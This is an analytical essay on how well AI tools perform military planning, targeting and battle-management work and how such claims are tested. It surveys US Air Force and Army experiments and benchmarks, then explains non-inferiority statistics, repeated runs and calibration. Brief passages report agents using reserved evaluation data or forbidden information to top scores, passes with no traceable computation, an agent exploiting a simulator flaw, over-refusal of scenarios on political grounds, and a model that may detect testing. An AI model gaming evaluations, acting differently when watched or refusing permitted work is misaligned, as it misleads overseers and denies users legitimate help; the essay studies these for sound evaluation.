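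In April 2025, US and Canadian air battle managers had to work out which actions, such as a strike, rescue or resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable for each object in a simulated battle. According to an official release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and training, then a similar one with prototype software from four companies and an in-house team.

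Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the experiment, said that crews with the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

Of these figures, only the seven-fold gain is for people using the software. The others, as Cannon worded them, are for the software's own output. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* instead reported that the tools doubled the number of problems people could address. That would be a more useful result, but it doesn't follow from Cannon's wording, because a crew that checks each answer may get through far fewer problems than the software does.

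It is also unclear whether Cannon's "on par" means that the software and the crews had the same error rate or made the same number of errors. If the rates were the same, the software produced about three times as many invalid solutions as the crews, along with three times as many valid ones. If the numbers were the same, the software's error rate was much lower.

The order of the two phases could have favoured the software too, because the crews had already practised on a similar scenario by the time they used it. Practice alone is unlikely to make trained battle managers seven times faster, but it could account for some of the gain. The usual remedy is to have half the crews start with the tools and the other half without them.

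### DASH 2: matching weapons to targets

In the second experiment, in July 2025, crews had to choose the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, and was about as accurate. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

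Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, was less enthusiastic a few days later. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he said that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten, but that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud. Claude attributed such errors to the short development time and expected fewer in later versions.

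The two accounts are compatible, because software "on a par" with people can still produce bad plans, as people do. Claude gave no error rate for either, but the release gives a validity figure of 70 per cent for one tool. If the crews also got 70 per cent right, their three plans would include about one bad one, the AI's ten about three, and a batch of 6,000 about 1,800. The error rate would be the same, but nobody could check 6,000 plans by hand, and it takes an expert to spot an error like the one Claude described.

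According to the release, a single change to the algorithm would have raised that tool's validity from 70 per cent to more than 90, so one flaw must have caused more than two thirds of its bad recommendations. The developer can fix that flaw, though Henley doesn't report a rerun with the fix in place. A commander still can't count on a long list of options to contain a safe one, because a tool that doesn't account for cloud may make the same mistake in every option.

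### DASH 3: drafting whole plans

In September 2025, the task was to draft full courses of action. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain took part, with tools from six companies and the in-house team. Some problems were ordinary Air Force work, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft after damage to their base. Others were more unusual, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel drifting at sea.

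Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took around 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97 per cent were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The organisers monitored the tools for hallucinations, meaning made-up or irrelevant output, and observed none.

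This result comes closest of all the DASH results to supporting a claim that AI outperforms staff, but it also needs the most qualification. Colonel John Ohlund, who had taken over the Air Force team, gave many of the qualifications in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97 per cent is the score of the best of several tools, and picking the winner after the test inflates its score. If six equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and every plan had an 85 per cent chance of being valid, the highest score would be about 94 per cent on average. The winner's score is still worth knowing because the Air Force would buy the best tool, but testing it again on new problems would give a fair estimate. The human figure describes typical performance, not the best crew's. Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 49 points, but Henley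 gives no validity figures for the other tools, so readers can't tell whether the winner was typical or exceptional.

The winning tool also had a good deal of human help. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with material ranging from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics. The company behind the winning tool standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages into a form the tool could use. The crews had to read and remember the material, and Ohlund said they often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

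Perfect recall is a real advantage of software and should count in the comparison. But the reported minute doesn't appear to include the time the company spent preparing the data, which somebody would have to do again whenever the data changed. The crews might also have done better with a well-organised reference table made from the same cleaned data. Without testing crews with such a table, testers can't tell how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much from the cleaned data.

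The crews were working outside their specialism, so the 48 per cent is not a human baseline for qualified staff doing their own jobs. Most crew members had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. A larger headquarters would normally give the jamming problem to somebody who knows about jamming. The crews also had only an hour to solve problems that spanned several domains, such as air, sea, space and cyber, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress.

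Ohlund responds that battle managers will face such problems in a future war. After a later experiment, he argued that they may lack the authority to order a space or cyber operation but still have to prepare the options for a general who has it. This is a reasonable defence of the scenarios, but it makes the result evidence for a different claim, that AI can help a small Air Force crew cover for specialists it doesn't have.

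Using unclassified data probably hurt the crews more than the software. The material was new to both, but the crews normally work on classified networks with real performance figures, so having only approximations took away some of the value of their experience. The simulation didn't fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH 2 involved cloud, so it would be useful to know whether any tool had to deal with cloud in DASH 3.

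Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's Transformational Model, which divides battle management into separate decisions. (AFCEA, a military communications association, describes the model as mapping more than 50 decision points across C2.) If a tool did each step correctly 97 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent and never corrected, only 67 per cent of plans would be free of mistakes. Real errors wouldn't be so independent, and people would catch some of them, but success at one step is still weak evidence of success across all 13.

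Henley doesn't report who judged the plans, what made a plan "tactically valid", or whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

DASH 3 still shows that at least one tool, given clean data, could turn an unfamiliar problem into plans in about a twentieth of the time that people took, and the assessors accepted nearly all of those plans. A fairer comparison might shrink the 49-point gap a lot, but it probably would not eliminate it. Even imperfect drafts would be useful to a hurried crew working outside its own field. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the tools' drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use or could replace human planners on its own.

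The published accounts of all three experiments leave out handback, including whether any tool gave a warning with its bad plans and whether the crews caught them. If 97 per cent of plans are good, about one in 33 would be bad, which is rare enough that officers could start to see checking as a waste of time.

### The Air Force experiments of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in sequence in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second chose the means, and a third built a plan around that choice. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that an "orchestrator" from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools, and that Space Force personnel worked alongside the Air Force crews.

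This is a harder and more realistic test than the separate experiments, because each tool has to work with the previous tool's mistakes. For example, if the chosen action is wrong, finding a weapon well suited to it doesn't help. The Air Force hasn't reported how often the final plans were valid. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that data analysis was still under way and that early trends showed significantly faster decision-making, as before.

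The most specific figure comes from a participant, Captain Adam Sochia, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. This is one team's estimate, and the team had also had a week of practice. The laboratory's lead for the experiment described a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second week, but the developers were changing the tools throughout while the crews were learning to use them, so either the changes or the crews' experience could have caused the increase.

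At another DASH in July, teams built tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). In the full release, Henley describes baseline runs, runs with the companies' tools, and software that measured both in real time. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement while crews were working, which is a good way to test whether a tool keeps applying old instructions. The release includes no performance figures, though the Air Force evidently collected some.

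Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would resemble command more closely. A bare percentage of "valid" plans would then mean even less, and the Air Force would need to publish how it scores the plans.

### The Army War College wargames

The US Army War College has looked more closely at how staff use AI than at whether AI outperforms them. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a wargame on 18 July 2025 in which a team could use Donovan, a Scale AI product that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Drawing on lessons from earlier games, the instructors discouraged the team from using it at the outset, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

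Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players took 30 minutes to realise this, and even then one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the delay nearly cost the team the game.

The mistake is similar to the ones Claude described in DASH 2, where a plan reads well but omits a constraint, but the War College account also follows what the people did next. An Air Force assessor would have marked this plan invalid and moved on. Here it influenced the team's thinking for half an hour, an effect that a count of valid plans doesn't measure.

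Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July, in which Army strategists in training wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. The students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the first recommendation from the AI, Donovan. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought was an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't reason about something it has no precedent for.

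That conclusion seems too strong. The students also missed Taiwan, and nobody concludes that they are incapable of such reasoning. The scenario didn't mention Taiwan, and other models, or the same model asked what the team had overlooked, might have raised it. The exercise does show that the AI failed on that occasion to catch something the students had missed, which matters if a staff is relying on it to do so.

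The article calls the evidence from both games "anecdotal and experiential", and nobody scored the AI against the staff in either. GPT-4o was more than a year old by then, and the players used it as an assistant, not as an agent working through a long task by itself.

Another War College exercise came closer to a proper comparison. A visiting foreign officer had a team of AI agents plan in parallel with a human team using traditional methods. The results were "broadly similar", although the two teams emphasised different things and produced very different amounts of detail in the limited time. This account, which gives no scores, appears in a reply to a reader's comment below the podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (Wilcox, Metcalf and Spahr, 2026).

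Two "broadly similar" plans could both be good, or they could share the same obvious choices and the same oversight. Still, giving two independent teams the same problem avoids the order effect in DASH 1 and keeps the AI's first idea from influencing the people. Repeating the exercise with several teams and blind graders would give the college better evidence on planning than anything the Air Force has published.

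### WARBENCH: many scenarios but no staff

Unlike the DASH experiments, WARBENCH, the benchmark of situations from past wars, includes no human baseline in its main results, but Li and colleagues do publish their rubric, the number of scenarios and every model's score. They mark tactical quality out of ten and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.84. It scored 0.95 when the sides were fairly evenly matched but 0.76 when one was more than three times as strong as the other, and it did better in open country than in cities. These differences help testers define an operating envelope, but they don't show whether the model is better or worse than human staff, because officers would probably find uneven fights and cities harder too.

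When Li and colleagues removed 40 per cent of the sentences in each scenario, Claude's score fell to 0.74, and at 60 per cent it fell to 0.52. It fell further, to 0.48, when they instead replaced 40 per cent of the tactical data points with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the rest.

Altered reports would hurt a human staff's performance too. If a false report that the enemy is north of the river replaces the true one, perhaps no reader could recover the truth, and a low score would then reflect bad information more than bad reasoning. Testing officers on the same altered reports would show how much of the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 was avoidable.

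More worryingly, Li and colleagues observed that models short of information fell back on crude measures such as troop numbers instead of defaulting to caution or asking for clarification. This looks like a failure to hand decisions back, though the example prompt in the paper orders the model to draft a detailed course of action, which leaves it little room to do anything else. An officer given the same order might also write a plan without mentioning the gaps. A fairer test would give the models an explicit option to pass the decision to someone.

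GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent of the scenarios. All three commercial models refused the ones linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, although the violence was comparable. These refusals seem to depend on the politics of the subject rather than the difficulty of the decision, so testers shouldn't count them as handbacks.

The scores come from three AI judges that were also among the nine models tested. AI judges matched human experts' verdicts about 89 per cent of the time when they had rubrics written by experts in military law, and 71 per cent without them. But that check covered breaches of the law in 27 scenarios, so it doesn't establish that an experienced planner would agree with the 0.84 for tactics.

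Li and colleagues also used WARBENCH to test three small models on a laptop, which is relevant to agents that have to work without a link to a data centre. The models scored at most 0.22, and compressing them further made them worse. Even the most compressed versions made a decision within five seconds in less than 15 per cent of scenarios. The tests date from January and February 2026, so newer small models may do better. Even so, a trial of a large model in a data centre does not show how well the smaller one that a ship might have to use when an enemy cuts its communications would perform.

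### Learned commanders in simulated battles

Earlier work compared people with AI that learned by fighting simulated battles rather than by reading text. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory adapted the computer game StarCraft II to represent a brigade attacking across a dry riverbed (*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, 2021). The AI gained points for crossing and for destroying enemy units, and lost points for retreating or losing its own units.

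An AI commander trained on 8,000 simulated battles fought 100 test battles against the game's built-in opponent, and a human player fought ten. The AI scored slightly better than the human and lost fewer units. Goecks and colleagues conclude that trained algorithms can "outperform significantly" human baselines, but they describe the result of this experiment as comparable performance with a slight advantage. One player of unstated military experience is also a poor substitute for a brigade staff.

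The same team tried the scenario in OpSim, a military simulator. Compared with a commander that followed rules written by military experts, the learned commander cut average losses on its own side from about 4 units to 0.4 and raised enemy losses from 5.4 to 8.4. This is a much larger advantage, but the comparison was not with people.

Simulators also reward tricks that wouldn't work in war. In early experiments, the learning agent exploited a flaw that let armoured vehicles cross ground that should have been impassable. A language model has no such history, but a developer who keeps adjusting an agent to raise its simulated score could create the same problem.

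### How strong the evidence is for each kind of work

Planning has the strongest direct evidence, because DASH 3 scored human and software plans in the same experiment. AI did better by a wide margin, but the problems were short and tactical, the data was prepared, and the crews were working outside their specialism. The result doesn't extend to a division staff with two days to plan an operation, where success may depend more on noticing what the orders leave out. Even the best models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested on longer briefs of this kind missed a good deal, and nobody gave human planners the same briefs for comparison.

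The evidence on allocation is weaker. DASH 2 compared people and software at matching weapons to targets and found their accuracy "on par", but valid matches can still add up to a poor allocation. Suppose there are 20 targets and the only nearby bomber could destroy any of them. A tool could recommend that bomber for all 20 and get every match right, even though the commander has only one to send. The published results don't show how well the tools or the crews handled cases where several targets needed the same weapon. Goecks and colleagues mention an air-defence study in which a machine-learned commander won more often than human experts. That study comes closer to real allocation, but its simulated attackers followed fixed or random routes, so they couldn't exploit the defender's habits.

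The comparisons described here provide the least evidence about fusion. The 2025 DASH tasks started with objects and targets already in the picture, so a crew or a tool could score full marks without having to determine whether two reports described the same convoy. MASH may have gone further. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that its tools analysed incoming information "to identify and categorize potential entities", but Henley describes the first function only as recommending actions against a target, and neither gives an accuracy figure. WARBENCH gave models contradictory reports but scored only the resulting decisions, so a model could mistake two convoys for one and lose no points if it still chose a sensible roadblock.

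## How many trials a claim of human-level performance needs

The Air Force hasn't published how many plans its DASH percentages are based on, and that number limits what the percentages can show. A few dozen plans would be enough to show that a tool beats a crew that gets half its plans wrong. It takes hundreds to show that an agent is about as good as a competent staff, and often more to show that it hardly ever makes a grave mistake.

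### Why "no significant difference" does not show parity

Suppose a staff writes 18 valid plans out of 20 and an agent writes 14 out of 20. A standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.24, which means that two equally good planners would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A tester could truthfully report no significant difference, but the trial was too small to show whether the agent matches the staff. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results, runs from the agent being 44 percentage points worse to 4 points better.

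*Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, points out that using fewer participants makes a statistically insignificant difference more likely without making the two groups more alike. If developers could claim human-level performance from such a result, they would have an incentive to run as few trials as possible.

### The non-inferiority test

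A non-inferiority test makes the agent's side prove its case. Let D be the agent's true success rate minus the staff's, and let the margin M be the largest shortfall that commanders would accept. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) writes out the hypotheses for two AI configurations, and they work equally well for an agent and a staff:

H0: D ≤ −M (the agent is worse by the margin or more)

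H1: D > −M (any shortfall is smaller than the margin)

Testers reject H0 if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for D lies above −M. With a margin of five points, an interval from −3 to +4 passes and one from −8 to +9 fails, although both centre on a half-point lead for the agent. Because the interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, an agent whose true shortfall equals the margin would pass about one time in forty.

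The number of plans needed from each side is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + s(1 − s)] / (D + M)²

where a and s are the true success rates of the agent and the staff. The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5 per cent error. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which is the chance that the trial passes an agent with success rate a. If both sides write valid plans 90 per cent of the time and the margin is five points, n is 7.85 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 565 plans per side. These sizes are illustrative, and they change a lot with the assumptions:

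| Staff's true validity | Agent's true validity | Margin | Plans per side (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 points | 140 |
| 90% | 90% | 5 points | 565 |
| 90% | 90% | 2 points | 3,530 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 110 |
| 90% | 88% | 5 points | 1,700 |

A small trial is enough to verify human-level performance when the agent is clearly better than the staff, but an agent that is slightly worse and still acceptable needs a very large one.

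The time needed to produce 565 plans depends on the task. Crews in DASH 3 took about 19 minutes per plan, so 565 plans would take about 180 hours of crew time, which is feasible for an air force. If each plan took a team a week, 565 would take that team more than ten years. Giving the AI and the human staff the same problems can reduce the number needed. If both tend to fail on the same hard problems, so that exactly one side produces a valid plan on only one problem in ten, about 315 shared problems would be enough.

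A medical trial of AI provides a real example. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening by radiologists with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. They compared the rates of cancers that screening missed and doctors found later. The margin was 20 per cent, so to pass, the ratio of the AI-supported rate to the standard rate needed a confidence interval with an upper end below 1.20. The ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed.

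With the same ratio, a trial a tenth the size would have had a confidence interval of about 0.34 to 2.3. It would also have found no significant difference, but it could not have ruled out that AI more than doubled the rate of missed cancers. The trial had to be large because fewer than two women in a thousand had a missed cancer. Grave errors in a headquarters should be rare too, so tests there also need many trials.

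### Justifying the margin

Testers should set the margin before they see any results, and base it on the harm that a shortfall would do. If 90 per cent of a staff's plans are valid, a five-point margin lets the agent write 50 per cent more bad plans than the staff, or 15 in 100 instead of 10. A brigade that drafts 40 plans would then get two more bad ones each day. That may be tolerable if officers have time to check every plan, but not if the agent carries out its plans without review. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares AI decision methods, uses a two-point margin and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review.

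The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects choosing a margin to fit the budget, which testers will be tempted to do because a smaller margin takes more trials to test. If no feasible clinical trial can rule out a meaningful loss, the guideline says researchers should acknowledge that they can't demonstrate non-inferiority to the expected standard. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification for the margin in only 54 per cent of 114 trials, although the documents needed to check some of the others were not available.

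The European Medicines Agency also doesn't accept a new treatment's other expected advantages as a reason to widen the margin. A military developer would probably want to widen it for speed, arguing that somewhat worse plans are acceptable from an agent that is 20 times faster. Speed matters in a fight, but testers can include it in the score by counting any plan that misses the deadline as a failure, whether it comes from the agent or the human staff.

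### Careless trials favour the agent

Careless work can hide a real shortfall in a non-inferiority test, whereas it tends to hide a real advantage in an ordinary test of whether the agent is better. Suppose 90 per cent of the staff's plans and 80 per cent of the agent's are valid, and the raters misjudge three plans in ten. The raters would then accept 66 per cent of the staff's plans and 62 per cent of the agent's. The ten-point shortfall would appear as four points, so a large enough trial with a five-point margin would probably pass the agent.

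This worry is realistic because trained planners often disagree about military plans. The medical guideline's preferred check is a third group that gets a placebo. A headquarters could use trainees as the third group. If the trial can't distinguish trainees from qualified crews, it can't show that the agent matches the qualified crews either.

### What sample size does to a headline

In DASH 3, 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were valid. Taking two illustrative totals, if that figure came from 29 valid plans out of 30, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 83 to 99.9 per cent; if it came from 291 out of 300, the interval would run from roughly 94 to 99 per cent. Even the smaller trial would leave the tool well ahead of the crews, 48 per cent of whose plans were valid. But a commander deciding how carefully to check the tool's plans wants to know whether one in six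 is bad or one in a hundred, and a trial of 30 plans is too small to tell.

The report of no observed hallucinations in DASH 3 has the same weakness. If an agent fails at a rate p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n (the rule of three). With no hallucinations in 30 plans, the true rate could still be almost 10 per cent.

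### Rare, grave errors

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a plan for testing AI agents that work on networks, uses the same calculation and concludes that a claim of less than 1 per cent damage needs a few hundred runs for each combination of conditions. A limit of one grave error in 200 trials would need 600 trials without one. But an agent that makes one such error in 400, half the permitted rate, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing all 600 without an error. A test with more trials that allows a few errors would be less likely to reject a good agent.

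A trial without an error should also count only if the error was possible in that trial. If 250 of the 300 scenarios have no civilian vehicles, they provide no evidence that the agent can tell a bus from a troop carrier. Only the other 50 count, so the upper bound on the rate of that error is 3/50, or 6 per cent.

Public reports often leave out information readers need for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero or near-zero results reported by AI developers and notes that "0%" without a number of trials or a rounding rule doesn't establish that there were no failures. For example, four failures in 1,000 trials would round to 0%.

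*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that for any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result provides no informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts are. It also considers a model that detects that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout, in which case hundreds of clean trials might provide little more evidence than a few.

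Average success rates hide grave errors because such errors are rare. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 decisions. One miscounts trucks 40 times, and the other labels ten civilian buses as troop carriers. The second appears better, with a success rate of 99 per cent against 96. Testers can correct this by weighting errors by severity, but they need to choose the weights carefully. Rabanser and colleagues give low-severity violations a weight of 0.25 and high-severity ones a weight of 1. With those weights, the agents would tie at ten points each, and few commanders would accept that the two are equally good.

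Weighting the buses more heavily would rank the agents more sensibly. But under any fixed weight, an agent could make up for a misidentified bus by counting enough trucks correctly. This is another reason to give grave errors their own absolute limit. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for much the same reason.

### Many runs on few scenarios

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but testers rarely have hundreds of scenarios, so they run a few scenarios many times. If an agent misreads the terrain in one scenario, it will probably misread it again when that scenario is rerun, so the second failure adds little information.

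*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which comes from survey research. For N runs in total, with m runs of each scenario,

effective number of trials = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios. If ρ is 0, repeating a scenario is as informative as running a new one. If ρ is 1, every run of a scenario gives the same result, so repeats add no information.

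With 20 scenarios, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.3 = 9.7, so the 600 runs are equivalent to about 62 independent trials. Five runs of each scenario would be equivalent to about 45, with a sixth of the work. More runs of these 20 scenarios can never raise the figure above 20/0.3, or about 67. If none of the 600 runs contained a grave error, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the grave error rate at about 5 per cent, rather than the 0.5 per cent it would give for 600 independent trials.

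Measured correlations can be much higher than 0.3. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, generates many questions from each of its rules, and results on questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9. Its several thousand questions therefore provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error on a typical score from 1.2 to 7.5 points, which makes it impossible to rank three leading models with close scores.

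The correction applies to people as well. If ten crews write 57 plans each and the correlation within a crew is only 0.1, their 570 plans give about as much information as 86 independent ones. Richard and colleagues warn that correlated errors can make results look more certain than they are. The 180 hours of crew time in the earlier example would therefore have to come from many different crews. An agent's trials can also be correlated, because what it stores in memory during one run may affect the next. Testers can clear the memory between runs, but they then need separate trials of the agent with its memory intact.

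### How much agents vary between identical runs

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, which is often poor. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents five times each on 50 professional tasks. The share of tasks on which an agent's result moved between pass, partial credit and fail ranged from 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second benchmark, of command-line work, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks on its first run but failed 21 of them at least once in the repeats. Even five runs measure consistency only roughly. In a separate set of runs on 87 tasks, including the same 50, Sonnet's result moved between pass, partial credit and fail on only 25 per cent.

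Small early differences between an agent's runs can grow until one run succeeds and another fails. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. Two were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), but then one searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. This happened at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token. An agent's score on all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

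Those models were older and weaker, but comparisons of newer agents are unreliable too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent program and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. When they compared two combinations using the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 per cent of the time. A military test office that ran each agent only three times could easily buy the weaker one.

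With a fixed number of runs, testers should usually cover many scenarios and repeat each a few times. They should report the share of scenarios in which the agent succeeds every time, as well as its average success rate. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 34 per cent of tasks on an average attempt, 53 per cent at least once in five attempts and only 16 per cent in all five. If an agent fails on every river crossing and nowhere else, commanders can leave river crossings out of the operating envelope, but they can't do that if the same number of failures is scattered at random.

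### Picking the winner and leaked scenarios

Testing several tools makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. If six tools are all worse than the staff by the full margin, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 14 per cent if their results are independent. Testers can divide the permitted 2.5 per cent error among the six tools, which raises the requirement in the main example from 565 to about 870 plans per side. Alternatively, they can choose the best tool on one set of scenarios and run the full non-inferiority test on it with a fresh set.

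The top scorer may also have won by breaking the rules. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, ten of the 312 runs trained on data reserved for evaluation or used forbidden information from the cases they were scoring. The seven highest-scoring runs were among those ten. Sediqin and colleagues found no traceable computation behind 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21 passes on the professional tasks.

Scenarios can also leak into training. A published wargame may be in a model's training data, and a developer who sees the test scenarios can tune the tool to them without intending to cheat. An agent with web access might look up the answer. Sealed scenarios help, provided testers retire each one once a developer has seen it. Testers can also change the names, terrain and force sizes in an old scenario while keeping its difficulty. If the agent's score falls sharply on the altered version, memorisation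 is a likely reason.

Even without a leak, good scores can fail to carry over to new conditions. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' flight-delay models on flights from a later year, the improvement over the starting code was only a third as large. For a headquarters, the equivalent would be a new opponent or theatre, so the final scenarios should include new opponents or theatres.

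### Searching for failures

If an agent makes a certain grave error once in 1,000 decisions, 300 random trials have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. A targeted search is more likely to find it. Testers try situations they expect to cause trouble, such as decoys at dusk, contradictory reports or a unit with two names, and then vary the ones that produce errors. Developers can then work on fixing each failure, and commanders can exclude or watch for the conditions that caused it.

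The failure rate in such a search isn't the rate a headquarters should expect. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational testing as using representative personnel under conditions as close as possible to combat, and a search deliberately departs from those conditions. Suppose the agent fails in 40 of 200 cases with decoys at dusk (20 per cent). If such cases make up 1 per cent of its decisions in service, they add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall failure rate. To estimate the overall rate, testers need trials of each kind of case, weighted by how often each occurs in service.

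In war the enemy has some control over those weights. An opponent who learns that decoys at dusk fool the agent will use more of them, and the failure rate could climb towards 20 per cent even if the agent doesn't change. Testers should give commanders both the overall rate under expected conditions and the rate under the worst conditions an enemy could plausibly create.

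## Whether the system knows when it is likely to be wrong

A failure rate describes a batch of decisions, but an officer looking at one fused picture needs to know whether that picture is likely to be wrong. An agent can hand a decision back in time only if something warns of the error. The usual warning is low confidence, meaning a low estimate of the chance that the agent is right.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

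An agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and always states 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so its confidence is useless for choosing which decisions to hand back. Calibration and discrimination therefore need separate measures.

Testers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort decisions into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of decisions that were right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin. For discrimination, they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties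 counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The three invented agents below each get 80 of 100 decisions right:

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
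| C | 80% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| D | 95% on the 80 right answers, 85% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.21 | 1 | 0.15 |
| E | 95% on 80 decisions (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Agent D is badly calibrated. Every answer it gives with 85 per cent confidence is wrong, so a commander who took that figure literally would be misled. However, a rule with a 90 per cent confidence threshold would hand back all of D's errors and none of its correct answers. Agents C and D have nearly the same Brier score, so testers should also report ECE and AUROC.

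These measures require a sample of errors. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time makes about five errors in 100 trials, which is too few to assess discrimination well.

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent calibrated at each step of a long task may not be calibrated over the whole trajectory. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with a calibrated confidence of 95 per cent. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right about 60 per cent of the time, but the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent depending on how often errors fall in the same trajectories. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore scores a trajectory by its last, average and lowest confidence. The lowest is probably the most useful for a staff, since one bad step, such as merging two convoys, can ruin everything after it.

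### Getting a confidence figure from an agent

The simplest method is to ask the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings are usually too high. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that they also cluster around a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers, even after training meant to improve calibration. If an agent answers 90 for nearly everything, no threshold can separate the decisions it should hand back from those it can make itself.

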